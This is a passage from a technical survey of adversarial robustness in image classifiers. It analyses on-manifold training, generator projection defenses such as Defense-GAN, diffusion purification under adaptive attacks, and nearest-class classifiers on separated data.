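| On-manifold adversarial | 78.1% | 0.25% | 27.5% |
| Dual-manifold | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

On-manifold training raised robust accuracy within the distribution from almost nothing to 27.5%, while robust accuracy against arbitrary perturbations stayed at a quarter of a percent. Against a single-step attack on the pixels, the network kept 21.7% accuracy, compared with 2.6% after normal training. But an attack with more steps removed nearly all of that accuracy, which means few images had an r_unc above 4/255.

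The two columns can't be used to calculate a ratio of r_in to r_unc, because the latent attack has no limit on how much it changes pixels. For the same reason, the second row is consistent with the rule that r_unc never exceeds r_in. If 38.9% of images withstand every pixel change up to 4/255, they must also withstand every in-distribution change of that size, but the latent attack can make larger changes, and only 7.2% of images survive it. If the pixel attack missed little, at least 31% of the test images must have changed by more than 4/255 before the latent attack fooled the network.

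Dual-manifold training protected against the pixel attack almost as well as ordinary adversarial training. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every one of several pixel attacks, accuracy was 36.7% with dual-manifold training and 38.8% with ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, while dual-manifold training raised it above the level reached without adversarial training.

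The combination also helped against attacks that were not used in training. Lin and colleagues report about 10% higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training against simulated fog and against perturbations limited in the Euclidean norm. The Euclidean attack can move in any direction, so in-distribution training seems to help with arbitrary perturbations when ordinary adversarial training has already dealt with the directions off the support. Part of the gain may reflect the higher starting accuracy, which was 4.7 percentage points above that of ordinary adversarial training. The networks showed similar improvements on the original photographs, which need not lie in the generator's range.

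#### A penalty for leaving the distribution

More recent work steers training attacks towards the data without confining them to it. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) studies datasets in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Its training attack may change any pixel by up to 8/255, but is penalised when the network's internal features of the altered image stray from those typical of its class.

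The experiments used a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many training images as its smallest. The penalty alone raised robust accuracy from 25.9% to 27.6% overall, and from 12.1% to 15.8% for the rare classes. Spreading the classes more evenly in feature space raised overall robust accuracy to 28.6% without the penalty and 34.6% with it. The penalty seems useful, but the attack used in training could still produce images outside the distribution, so the gain does not show that in-distribution robustness carries over to arbitrary perturbations.

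It is also unclear how much the penalty reflects the shape of the data. It measures the distance to the outputs of a small generator for each class. As the paper writes the training objective, the generator minimises the squared distance between its output for a random latent vector and the features of a training image drawn independently at random. The generator does this best by ignoring the latent vector and always returning the average features of the class. The "manifold" would then be a single point, and the penalty would pull adversarial examples towards the centre of their class.

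Xian and colleagues also state a theorem that bounds the ordinary robust risk (the average worst-case loss over all permitted perturbations) by the risk under the penalised attack plus a term that vanishes as the penalty grows. Under a very strong penalty, only perturbations along the data matter, so if the theorem held in general, robustness within the distribution would imply robustness in every direction.

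The classifier sign(x1 + 10 · x2) is a counterexample when the data lie on the horizontal axis, the features are the inputs themselves, and the separate term for class geometry is switched off. With perturbations of up to 0.2 in the maximum norm, a data point at distance 1 from the origin keeps its label if it moves along the axis but can lose it if it moves off the axis. A stronger penalty removes this attack from the penalised risk but not from the robust risk. The paper's abstract makes a narrower claim, about robust risk in regions where data are dense.

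### How much of the input space a class fills

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that robustness on the data carries over so poorly to unconstrained attacks because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Each active feature then slightly disturbs the others. On ordinary data few features are active at once, so the disturbance stays small and the network can suppress it. An attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their disturbances add up.

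One test of this account used a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased their overlap, and the network became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, and in one comparison the ordinary network had twice the average interference of the robust one. For larger image networks, the experiments showed only that adversarially trained versions have activations that are easier to break down into separate features. None of the experiments compares r_in with r_unc. If the account is right, though, in-distribution training should protect only against combinations of features that occur in the data, which would fit the results on letters and photographs.

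The images that a network confidently assigns to a class show the same problem from the outside. The CIFAR-10 figures of Salvatore and colleagues, about 3,060 of 3,072 directions for a standard network and about 10 for photographs, are values of the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance of the sampled images along their j-th main direction. It equals the number of directions if the variance is the same in all of them, and 1 if the images vary in only one. A second method, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gives about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network's images.

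The contrast is even larger at higher resolution. In an ordinary ImageNet network, the regions spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 directions, while photographs spread over about 20. CLIP, which matches images with text instead of choosing from fixed classes, gave a similar result. Its region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

Across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%, the dimension declined but remained high even in the most robust networks. Their participation ratio was still about 250, and the neighbour method gave about 150.

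The dimension and the appearance of the samples also varied between classes of the same network. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,000 for frogs, and the samples still looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, it fell to 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples were recognisable animals.

The researchers also measured how far each search moved from its random starting image. The squared Euclidean distance was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Searches that started from photographs of other classes moved slightly shorter distances, which followed the same pattern. The distance from a photograph to a region with a different label is an upper bound on r_unc, so r_unc must be small if such regions lie close to the photographs.

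The study gives only indirect evidence about the gap, because it did not measure r_in and its search does not require the final image to resemble a photograph. If the regions move away from the photographs mainly in directions off the support, r_unc should rise faster than r_in and the gap should narrow. In the Wide ResNet of Fawzi and colleagues, for which both distances are available with and without adversarial training, r_unc did rise faster and the gap narrowed.

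Some of the correlation may come from the 90% confidence threshold that defines the regions. Standard networks often give photographs at least 95% confidence, but the robust networks typically give correctly labelled photographs only 60% to 70%. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore outside a robust network's region for cats. Lower confidence alone would make the regions smaller and farther away, even if the boundaries between labels didn't move. Adjusting the threshold to each network's usual confidence would separate this effect from any change in the boundaries.

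Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a simplified model in which a class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube of possible images. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all 3,072. The model reproduces the trend but not the scale of adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, fourteen times the perturbation limit of 0.5 on the RobustBench leaderboard.

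They conclude that solving the problem of adversarial examples requires training networks whose regions have dimensions as low as those of human concepts. The nearest-neighbour construction is a counterexample in principle. If it copies both the network's label and its confidence at the nearest point of the support, its confident regions can fill nearly every direction, yet its r_unc is still at least half of r_in.

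## Projecting inputs onto a learned generative model

A practical version of the nearest-neighbour construction has to use a trained generator in place of the unknown true support. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, call the simplest version Invert-and-Classify. It starts from some latent vector z and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the distance ‖g(z) − x‖₂ between the generated image and the input x. When the search stops, an ordinary classifier labels g(z) in place of x. (The full procedure also refuses inputs that end up too far from any generated image.)

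Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) applies this idea with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Gradient descent can get stuck, so Defense-GAN runs the search from 10 random starting points, with 200 steps each, and keeps the closest image.

### Defense-GAN under adaptive attack

Defense-GAN's reported accuracy on attacked MNIST digits was 96%. The original tests should have raised doubts, because an attack with no limit on perturbation size fooled the strongest model on fewer than 5% of images. Such an attacker can replace a 3 with a 7, so a working attack should always succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) concluded in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attack had failed because differentiating through hundreds of search steps gave useless gradients.

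They designed an adaptive attack, one that takes the defence into account, and accuracy fell to 55%. Jalal and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 3% with the same limit on perturbations, a Euclidean length of about 4.0. In that test, the defence ran 20,000 search steps from each of 20 starting points. With the original 200 steps and 10 starting points, accuracy was 5%.

PixelDefend is a similar defence for CIFAR-10. It looks for a highly probable image within a small distance of the input, whereas Defense-GAN looks for the nearest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the maximum norm.

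These results are consistent with the factor-of-two theorem, which guarantees robustness only if the classifier has a large r_in on the generator's range, the search finds nearly the closest image, and the range matches the data. Defense-GAN had trouble meeting all three conditions.

### A classifier with little robustness to pass on

Athalye and colleagues first considered the case where the search is perfect. For every test digit, they found a nearby image in the generator's range that the classifier got wrong. A perfect projection leaves such an image unchanged, so the classifier still gets it wrong. The average perturbation had length 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same kind of classifier undefended.

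These two numbers show how little the theorem could have promised. Suppose a test digit lies at distance η from the range, and the classifier labels its projection p₀ correctly. The misclassified image is about 2.1 from the digit, so it is at most 2.1 + η from p₀, and r_in(p₀) is no larger than that. The guarantee r_in(p₀)/2 − η is then at most 1.05 − η/2. Even with a perfect generator, this is less than the 1.45 that the undefended classifier already had. (These are averages, so the comparison may differ for individual digits.)

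The construction is guaranteed to help only when r_in is more than twice r_unc. Here the ratio of r_in to r_unc was about 1.5. Some of the networks that Fawzi and colleagues measured had much larger ratios, but those networks classified house numbers and photographs, for which good generators were harder to train.

### A search that misses

Much of Defense-GAN's remaining 55% accuracy came from errors in its search. The generator could produce the misclassified images exactly, so a perfect search would have returned them unchanged and every attack would have succeeded. Instead, gradient descent often ended at a different image, which the classifier labelled correctly.

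Jalal and colleagues removed this accidental protection by looking for generated images that stay misclassified after small random changes, so an inexact search no longer helped the defender. In the theorem, a search error of up to t lowers the guarantee to (r_in − t)/2. The error may help on a particular image, but an attacker can plan for it.

A more thorough search might not have made Defense-GAN safer. Jalal and colleagues cite the original paper's warning that extra search steps can lower accuracy, because the search begins to reproduce the adversarial noise. If a generator of digits can reproduce that noise, its range contains more than digits. Reducing the search error then exposes this mismatch between the generator's range and the data.

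### A range that connects the classes

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, study one cause of such a mismatch. They assume that the data consist of n_X separate pieces with a little noise added, and that the latent vectors come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians. They then look at the region where the probability density exceeds a threshold, which they choose so that the region for the true data contains every piece but never joins two classes.

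Their theorem states that if n_Z is smaller than n_X and the generator is continuous, the corresponding region for the generated data has a different number of pieces. They argue that the generator therefore produces some point whose density is above the threshold in the generated distribution but below it in the true one. Intuitively, a continuous function can bend and stretch a connected set but cannot split it into separate pieces.

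The theorem is too strong as stated. In one counterexample, two classes lie at −1 and 1 on a line, each blurred by Gaussian noise, and the generator maps every latent number to the data value with the same percentile. This generator is continuous and turns a single Gaussian into exactly the data distribution, so the two regions agree at every threshold. It stretches the few latent numbers near zero across the gap between the classes, which keeps the density there low.

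The conclusion does hold if we limit how much the generator can stretch. Suppose the two pieces are at least c apart, the generator has Lipschitz constant L, and it sends equal shares of a single Gaussian to the two pieces. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the share of generated points that belong to neither piece is at least

2Φ(c/2L) − 1.

This is 38% when c = L and 4% when c = L/10.

Projection can return points between the classes even if they are rare, because it searches over all latent vectors without accounting for how likely each one is. A continuous generator whose latent vectors are drawn from a single Gaussian has a connected range, so some path of generated images leads from one class to another, and r_in shrinks to zero where the label changes. An attacker can exploit this path wherever it passes close enough to real inputs.

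Jang and colleagues tested the effect on three sets of points in the plane: two interlocking half-circles, three spirals and two concentric circles. For each set, they trained one generator with one fewer Gaussian than there were classes and another with one Gaussian per class. The generators with too few Gaussians produced points that connected the classes, while the others generally kept the classes apart. The researchers then moved points off the curves by 0.2, projected them back, and measured each point's final distance from its original position.

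| Data | Average error, too few Gaussians | Average error, one Gaussian per class |
|---|---|---|
| Half-circles | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Matching the number of classes cut the error by roughly three quarters. But if the errors are in the same units as the perturbation, leaving the points alone would have given an error of 0.2. By that standard, the mismatched generators increased the error on every data set, while the matched ones reduced it slightly on two and increased it on the spirals.

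The table also mixes two kinds of failure, since a search can end on a bridge or start near the wrong class and never leave. Searches with the matched generators avoided the second problem by starting from a point in each class. Jang and colleagues also tested both kinds of generator with the same number of starting points, using them to protect a deliberately overfitted classifier. The matched generators still produced decision regions that looked closer to those obtained with the true curves, so the bridges probably do some harm apart from the effect of the starting points.

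These generators were also reversible, so every point of the plane corresponds to exactly one latent vector. A perfect search over all latent vectors would therefore return every input unchanged and provide no protection. With such a generator, projection can only work if the search is restricted to likely latent vectors, and the guarantee then depends on which vectors count as likely.

### Training the classifier on the generator's range

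After breaking Invert-and-Classify, Jalal and colleagues used the same kind of attack to train a better classifier. Their Robust Manifold Defense searches for two latent vectors z and z′ whose images are close together but get very different classifier outputs, then trains the classifier to reduce the difference. In effect, this is an attempt to raise r_in on the generator's range.

The two images may be at most 2η + 2ε apart, where η is the distance from real inputs to the generator's range and ε is the size of the perturbation to withstand. Setting the guarantee r_in/2 − η equal to ε and solving for r_in gives this limit. If the classifier gives any two generated images within this distance the same label, a perturbation of size ε cannot change the label of the projected input.

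Jalal and colleagues apply the condition to the classifier itself, without a projection step, which leaves a gap in the argument. The classifier labels the perturbed input directly, so if its decision boundary is tilted, tiny perturbations off the range can change the label however large r_in is. Robustness to those perturbations requires an additional defense.

The condition also cannot hold everywhere if the range is connected, because the label has to change somewhere. Training can only move these changes to less likely images or make the classifier less confident near them.

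An experiment on celebrity faces shows mainly the second effect. Before training, the classifier gave different labels (male or female) to the two faces in 57% of the close pairs that the attack found. After training, it still did so for 22%, but the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities of the two faces had dropped from 2.47 to 0.08. The classifier's predictions had become uncertain for faces with features of both classes, which seems reasonable but does not amount to a large r_in.

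In the best-known result, on MNIST, Jalal and colleagues started with an adversarially trained classifier. They then alternated between one training step on 50 pairs of generated images and five passes of ordinary adversarial training, repeating the cycle about ten times. The table gives robust accuracy on the real test digits under a 40-step gradient attack that can perturb images in any direction.

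| Euclidean length | Adversarial training | TRADES | With generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

All three classifiers were trained against perturbations of length 1.5. When the attacker's limit rose to 2.5, the new one lost only one percentage point of accuracy, while the others lost 14 and 22. The small drop could mean that the classifier is exceptionally robust or that the attack followed misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues list an attack that barely improves with a larger limit as a sign of misleading gradients. A longer attack with 100 steps gave almost the same figures, but it used the same kind of gradients. The 96.26% is therefore an upper bound that a different attack might lower considerably.

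It is also unclear whether a larger r_in produced the gain. Jalal and colleagues did not measure r_in, and ten or so training steps with a weight of 0.01 are not much direct training. They suggest instead that the generated pairs pushed the original classifier out of an overfitted state, in which it withstood every attack on its training images but only about 90% on test images. Too many pairs made the classifier worse, because it overfitted to flaws in the generator and could end up guessing at random.

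### From projection to diffusion models

Later defences mostly replaced the search with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best known of these defences, DiffPure. It adds Gaussian noise to the input to drown out any adversarial perturbation, removes the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Researchers call this approach adversarial purification.

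In the ideal case, a diffusion model does something close to nearest-neighbour projection. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, describe the standard training objective. A network D, the denoiser, receives a noisy image and tries to minimise the average squared distance between its output and the clean original. Suppose the data consist of N equally likely images x₁, …, x_N, and that y is one of them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible originals, weighted by how probable each one is given y. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the density of the noise that would have been needed, so

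D(y) = Σ_i w_i · x_i, where w_i = exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖y − x_j‖²/2σ²).

The weights of any two images have the ratio

w_j / w_i = exp(−(‖y − x_j‖² − ‖y − x_i‖²)/2σ²).

If x_i is closer to y than x_j is, this ratio goes to zero as σ does. In the limit, all the weight is on the nearest training image, and the ideal denoiser becomes the nearest-neighbour rule. For example, if the data are the points 0 and 2 on a line and y = 0.9, the ideal denoiser returns 0.62 when σ = 0.5 and almost exactly 0 when σ = 0.1.

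Purifiers need a fair amount of noise, though, which makes them differ from exact projection even in this ideal case. Exact projection always returns the input 0.9 to the point 0. A purifier first adds noise, which pushes the input past the midpoint with probability Φ(−0.1/σ). With σ = 0.5, the input ends up at the wrong point 42% of the time. Even the unperturbed input 0 ends up at the wrong point 2.3% of the time, and 16% of the time with σ = 1. Nguyen and colleagues call these purification errors. Most purifiers keep the noise low to avoid them, although more noise hides perturbations better.

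Noise also biases the denoiser toward common images over rare ones. If the point 0 is nine times as common as the point 2, the ideal denoiser with σ = 0.5 gives them equal weight at 1.27 instead of at the midpoint. An input at the rare point can therefore move only 0.73 toward the common point before the common point gets more weight, whereas projection allows a move of 1 from either point.

Real denoisers are not ideal in this sense, and should not be, because an ideal denoiser for a finite training set ends up reproducing training images. A useful generator has to produce new images, but its training does not ensure that the result is the plausible image nearest to the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths or redirects the perturbation. Diffusion purifiers also noticeably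 change even clean images, whereas projection leaves any image already in the support unchanged.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, dispute the idea that purifiers project adversarial examples onto the data. They prove that gradient-based attacks in effect target the diffusion model instead of the classifier, so the purified images follow an adversarial distribution. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random noise that the purifier would use and found that the purifier could then no longer remove the perturbations, which showed that its robustness came mainly from the attacker not knowing the noise.

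The factor-of-two proof therefore does not apply to purifiers. It requires the output to be at least as close to the perturbed input as the original image is, and purifiers do not guarantee this.

### How well purifiers withstand strong attacks

To get accurate gradients, an attacker has to backpropagate through dozens of denoising steps and average over many random draws. This takes a lot of memory, and early tests used approximations. When *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used full gradients on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84%, compared with 81.45% under an approximate attack. The accuracy of GDMP, a variant that steers its output towards the input, dropped from 75.59% to 24.06%. *ADBM* (2024) later measured 41% to 46% for DiffPure in most of the settings tested.

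Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that randomness creates a further problem, because an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and get a new random draw each time. If an image fools the system on 10% of draws, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Most tests count only a single draw. According to *DiffBreak*, the robustness of diffusion purifiers collapses when a test accounts for repeated attempts.

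*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) gives the most informative recent numbers. Its purifier optimises the image towards a target that combines denoised versions from several noise levels. A second version, TARO-2-AA, adds a model of adversarial perturbations, learned from examples of attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | Main attack, 8/255 | Attack through all purification steps, 8/255 | Low-frequency attack |
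|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.25% | not reported | 0.0% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% | not reported |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% | 90.10% |

The main attack approximates the gradient through the purifier with a single step. When the attack followed every step, TARO-2's robust accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, to slightly below the 75.28% of the most robust adversarially trained model on the same data set. This stronger test used only 128 images, so the difference between the two models could be chance. The low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues makes smooth changes that denoisers tend not to remove. It reduced the robust accuracy of a newer version of DiffPure to zero, but it limits how different the image looks rather than the norm of the change, so the result doesn't support a definite conclusion about r_unc.

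Even the attacks at 8/255 may have missed some adversarial examples. Against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, TARO-2 had a robust accuracy of only 69.21%, although most classifiers are much more robust at this limit than at 8/255. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the weakness to smooth, spread-out distortions. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 2.3/255. If such distortions are the problem, an attacker with a limit of 8/255 could use them too, and the robust accuracy of 88.27% at that limit is too high. Adding a penalty that makes the denoised versions agree with each other raised the robust accuracy at Euclidean length 0.5 to 88.99%.

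Higher figures in the literature often come from weaker tests. In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report 92.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. In the same comparison, DiffPure gets 85.35%, about twice what the stronger evaluations found, although the classifier is different. Their other attacks ran for only 10 steps. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences because it could not get usable gradients.

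Purifiers do less well on ImageNet, where images are larger. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy for their own method under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and describe this as a record.

Projection returns the realistic output closest to the input, and either the realism or the closeness might protect a classifier. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the two. It studies networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, comparing versions trained to produce realistic results with versions trained only to stay close to the input. At 8/255 on ImageNet, robust accuracy with one network was 21.2% for the high-realism version and 8.6% for the low-realism version. With another network, the figures were 6.7% and 0.02%. Realistic output seems to make attacks harder even without a guarantee of closeness, but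 most images remained vulnerable.

Simpler transformations still protect much less well against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that shop on web pages. On a sample of 60 pages, compressing the page image as a JPEG gave 40.0% accuracy against attackers who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against those who did. For diffusion purifiers on these pages, robustness depended on the overall amount of noise, and adapting the noise to each input did not improve it.

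### Whether a certificate could supply r_in

All these percentages are only upper bounds. A certificate, which proves that the label stays constant within some region, could turn the factor-of-two theorem into a practical guarantee. Suppose a system receives a perturbed input x′, projects it exactly to p, and has a certificate that the classifier gives the same label to every point of the support less than R from p. Without seeing the original input x, the system can then guarantee that x has the same label as p if x lies on the support and is less than R/2 from x′, because x must then be less than R from p.

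Randomized Manifold Smoothing, the method of Niazi and colleagues that shapes its noise to match an input's neighbours in the training data, looks like a natural source of such certificates. On smile detection with the noise setting σ at 1.0, it certified the correct label for 86% of test images. (Standard smoothing scored 45%, but only because it had begun to answer "no smile" every time.) The certified region is an ellipsoid around x that extends farthest in the directions in which the neighbours vary most. If we divide each direction by the neighbours' standard deviation, the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius

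σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where p_A is a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label.

This region is small compared with the differences between real images. Niazi and colleagues use 100 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, so p_A cannot exceed 0.933 even if all the copies agree, and the radius is at most 1.5σ. In the same units, each of the 500 neighbours lies 22.3 from their average. This distance follows from linear algebra whenever the 500 points span as many dimensions as they can, if we ignore the minimum that the method sets for very small variances. With σ = 1, the certified radius is therefore at most 7% of the distance between a neighbour and the average.

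The region is also flat, while the support is presumably curved. It contains only points reached from x by adding combinations of the differences among the neighbours. The neighbours usually lie outside it, because x need not lie on the flat surface that passes through them. A certificate of this kind can be correct and still cover no point of the support other than x.

The last obstacle is that the certificate keeps the noise fixed to the shape chosen for x. For a different input, the method would choose different neighbours and noise, which makes it a different classifier. The theorem requires a single classifier whose labels stay the same across all nearby points of the support.

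Standard randomized smoothing avoids the last two problems, but its certificate already covers every direction. Projection could then only halve the guarantee.

Smoothing in the latent space is more promising. If adding random noise to z yields a proof that the label stays constant for all latent changes shorter than ρ, then the latent robustness r_Z is at least ρ. Converting this into a bound on r_in requires that distant latent vectors never produce nearly identical images. If the images g(z) and g(z′) are always at least ℓ · ‖z − z′‖ apart for some constant ℓ > 0, then r_in is at least ℓ · ρ. The limits in the earlier sections instead use an upper bound on the distance between generated images. A lower bound is harder to get for a trained generator, and none exists if two different latent vectors produce the same image.

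## Assigning inputs to the nearest class when classes are separated

If we know the true label of every point of the support, the nearest-neighbour construction only has to find the class closest to the input, without a generator or a trained network. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues used this rule in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) to argue that a classifier can become robust without losing accuracy.

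### A classifier without errors

Let X_1, …, X_K be the supports of the K classes, and let dist(x, X_i) be the distance from x to the nearest point of X_i. The data are r-separated if any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier is

g(x) = the class i with the smallest dist(x, X_i).

Take an input x of class y, and let a perturbation shorter than r move it to x′.

1. The point x belongs to X_y, so dist(x′, X_y) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ < r.
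2. Any point p of another class is at least 2r from x. By the triangle inequality, ‖x′ − p‖ ≥ 2r − ‖x′ − x‖ > r.

So x′ is closer to its own class than to any other, and g(x′) = y. The classifier labels every point of the support correctly, and it keeps doing so under every perturbation shorter than r, in any norm. (The published theorem includes perturbations of length exactly r, but there the distances can tie, as they do halfway between two points 2r apart.)

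This result is the factor-of-two guarantee with the true labels in place of f. The class nearest to x′ is the class of the support point nearest to x′, so the nearest-neighbour construction produces g. Here r_in(x) is at least 2r, so the guaranteed r_in(x)/2 is at least r. Because the labels are true, the guarantee covers robust accuracy, and g has 100% robust accuracy at every perturbation size below r.

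The assumption rules out any gradual transition between classes, so it fails for every continuous generator whose range is connected and contains more than one class. The perfect classifier therefore doesn't contradict the upper limits on robustness that Fawzi and colleagues derive for smooth generators.

### How far apart real images are

Yang and colleagues measured the distance, in the maximum norm, from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. They did this for four data sets, including Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs into nine broad categories. In the table, r is half the smallest distance between training images with different labels.

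| Data set | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of 255 steps in some colour value. Half that distance, r, is 27 steps, over three times the usual attack radius of 8. If the supports were as far apart as the samples, the nearest-class rule would have 100% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best trained model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28% at that radius. The margin is smallest on SVHN, where r is about one and a half times the attack radius.

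These figures leave out a few images. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled "1" in one place and "5" in another, which would make r zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one noisy, mislabelled image, out of 73,257. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three pairs of duplicates, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. Discarding labelling mistakes seems reasonable, but r is a fragile summary, because a single genuine pair of near-identical images from different classes would reduce it to almost zero, while r_in would stay large for nearly every other image.

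The best boundary also depends on the norm. A perturbation of Euclidean length s changes no colour value by more than s, so the maximum-norm rule for CIFAR-10 also withstands Euclidean perturbations shorter than 0.106, but the usual Euclidean limit is 0.5. A rule that used Euclidean distance to each class would probably be much more robust to Euclidean perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that no single boundary is best for every norm when the classes are two concentric spheres in d dimensions. The boundary halfway between the spheres in the maximum norm comes so close to the inner sphere that its Euclidean robustness is only of order 1/√d of the best possible.

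### Separated samples and separated supports

The table describes only finite samples. Adding more images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it, and the supports themselves might touch. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but argue that any close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none. On CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of new images would be. They add that if the samples are representative of the supports, a perfect classifier for the distribution does exist.

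This reply covers only distances to 50,000 particular training images, not to every image the other classes could contain. One of the paper's checks suggests how large the difference could be. When Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label, the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125. They take this as evidence that images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes.

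But 0.125 still gives an r of 0.063, twice the usual attack radius. Randomly labelled MNIST also passes, with an r of 0.116 against a radius of 0.1. When labels are random, all classes have the same support, so their true separation is zero. A sample can therefore look well separated even when the supports coincide, because images in a sample of this size lie far apart. This makes the table only weak evidence that the supports are separated.

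Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the training and test images together. At the usual radii, robust accuracy was 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10, so standard networks can evidently fit a robust boundary around nearly all of these images. Finding such a boundary without training on the test images appears harder. In the same paper, ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 93% on training images and 44% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap somewhat for most methods. With one setting of TRADES, it raised robust accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 52.3%.

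### Measuring distance to examples

A practical rule has to measure the distance to labelled examples instead of the support. The simplest version gives an input the label of its nearest example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work out how densely the examples must cover the support for this to be safe. Suppose every point of the support has an example within δ, and let a perturbation of length ε move an input off the support. Its nearest example of the right class is at most ε + δ away, while every point of another class is at least 2r − ε away. The label is therefore correct if

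δ < 2(r − ε).

The number of input values does not appear in this condition, so extra directions off the data do no harm by themselves. The dimension k of the support does matter, because the number of examples needed to cover it grows like (1/δ)^k.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with an idealised form of adversarial training, whose classifier is correct within r of each example and arbitrary elsewhere. Adversarial training needs δ ≤ r − ε, which is half the spacing that nearest-class assignment allows. For two parallel flat pieces of dimension k, they prove that adversarial training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples, or at least 32 times as many when k = 10.

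They also tested real networks on two parallel square planes separated by a distance of 2. Adversarially trained networks became easier to fool as the codimension rose, and with 6,498 examples they were still less robust than the nearest-neighbour rule with 450. The comparison probably favours the rule, though. The 450 examples amount to a 15 by 15 grid on each plane, and if the grids line up, the rule's boundary runs exactly halfway between the planes. The boundary would be uneven if the examples were placed randomly.

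For CIFAR-10, with r = 0.106 and ε = 0.031, the condition requires δ to be below 0.15. In the random-label check, a test image was on average 0.475 from the nearest training image with a different random label. That image is usually the nearest training image overall, since nine in ten have a different random label, so the typical spacing is about three times too wide. If the spacing shrinks like n^(−1/k) as the number n of examples grows, reducing it to 0.15 would take more than a billion images for k = 9, the lowest dimension that Haldar and colleagues estimate, and about 5 × 10^20 for k = 32, the highest. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so fewer images might be enough, but 50,000 are far too few for the guarantee.

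Tests on MNIST are consistent with this. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that the nearest-neighbour rule kept 78% accuracy on images, changed by up to 0.5 per pixel, that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%. But those images were made to fool the network. Another attack, which moved images away from examples of the right digit and towards examples of other digits, fooled the rule but not the network. Some of the resulting images had started to look like the other digit, so a change of label was arguably right.

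### Uncertain labels

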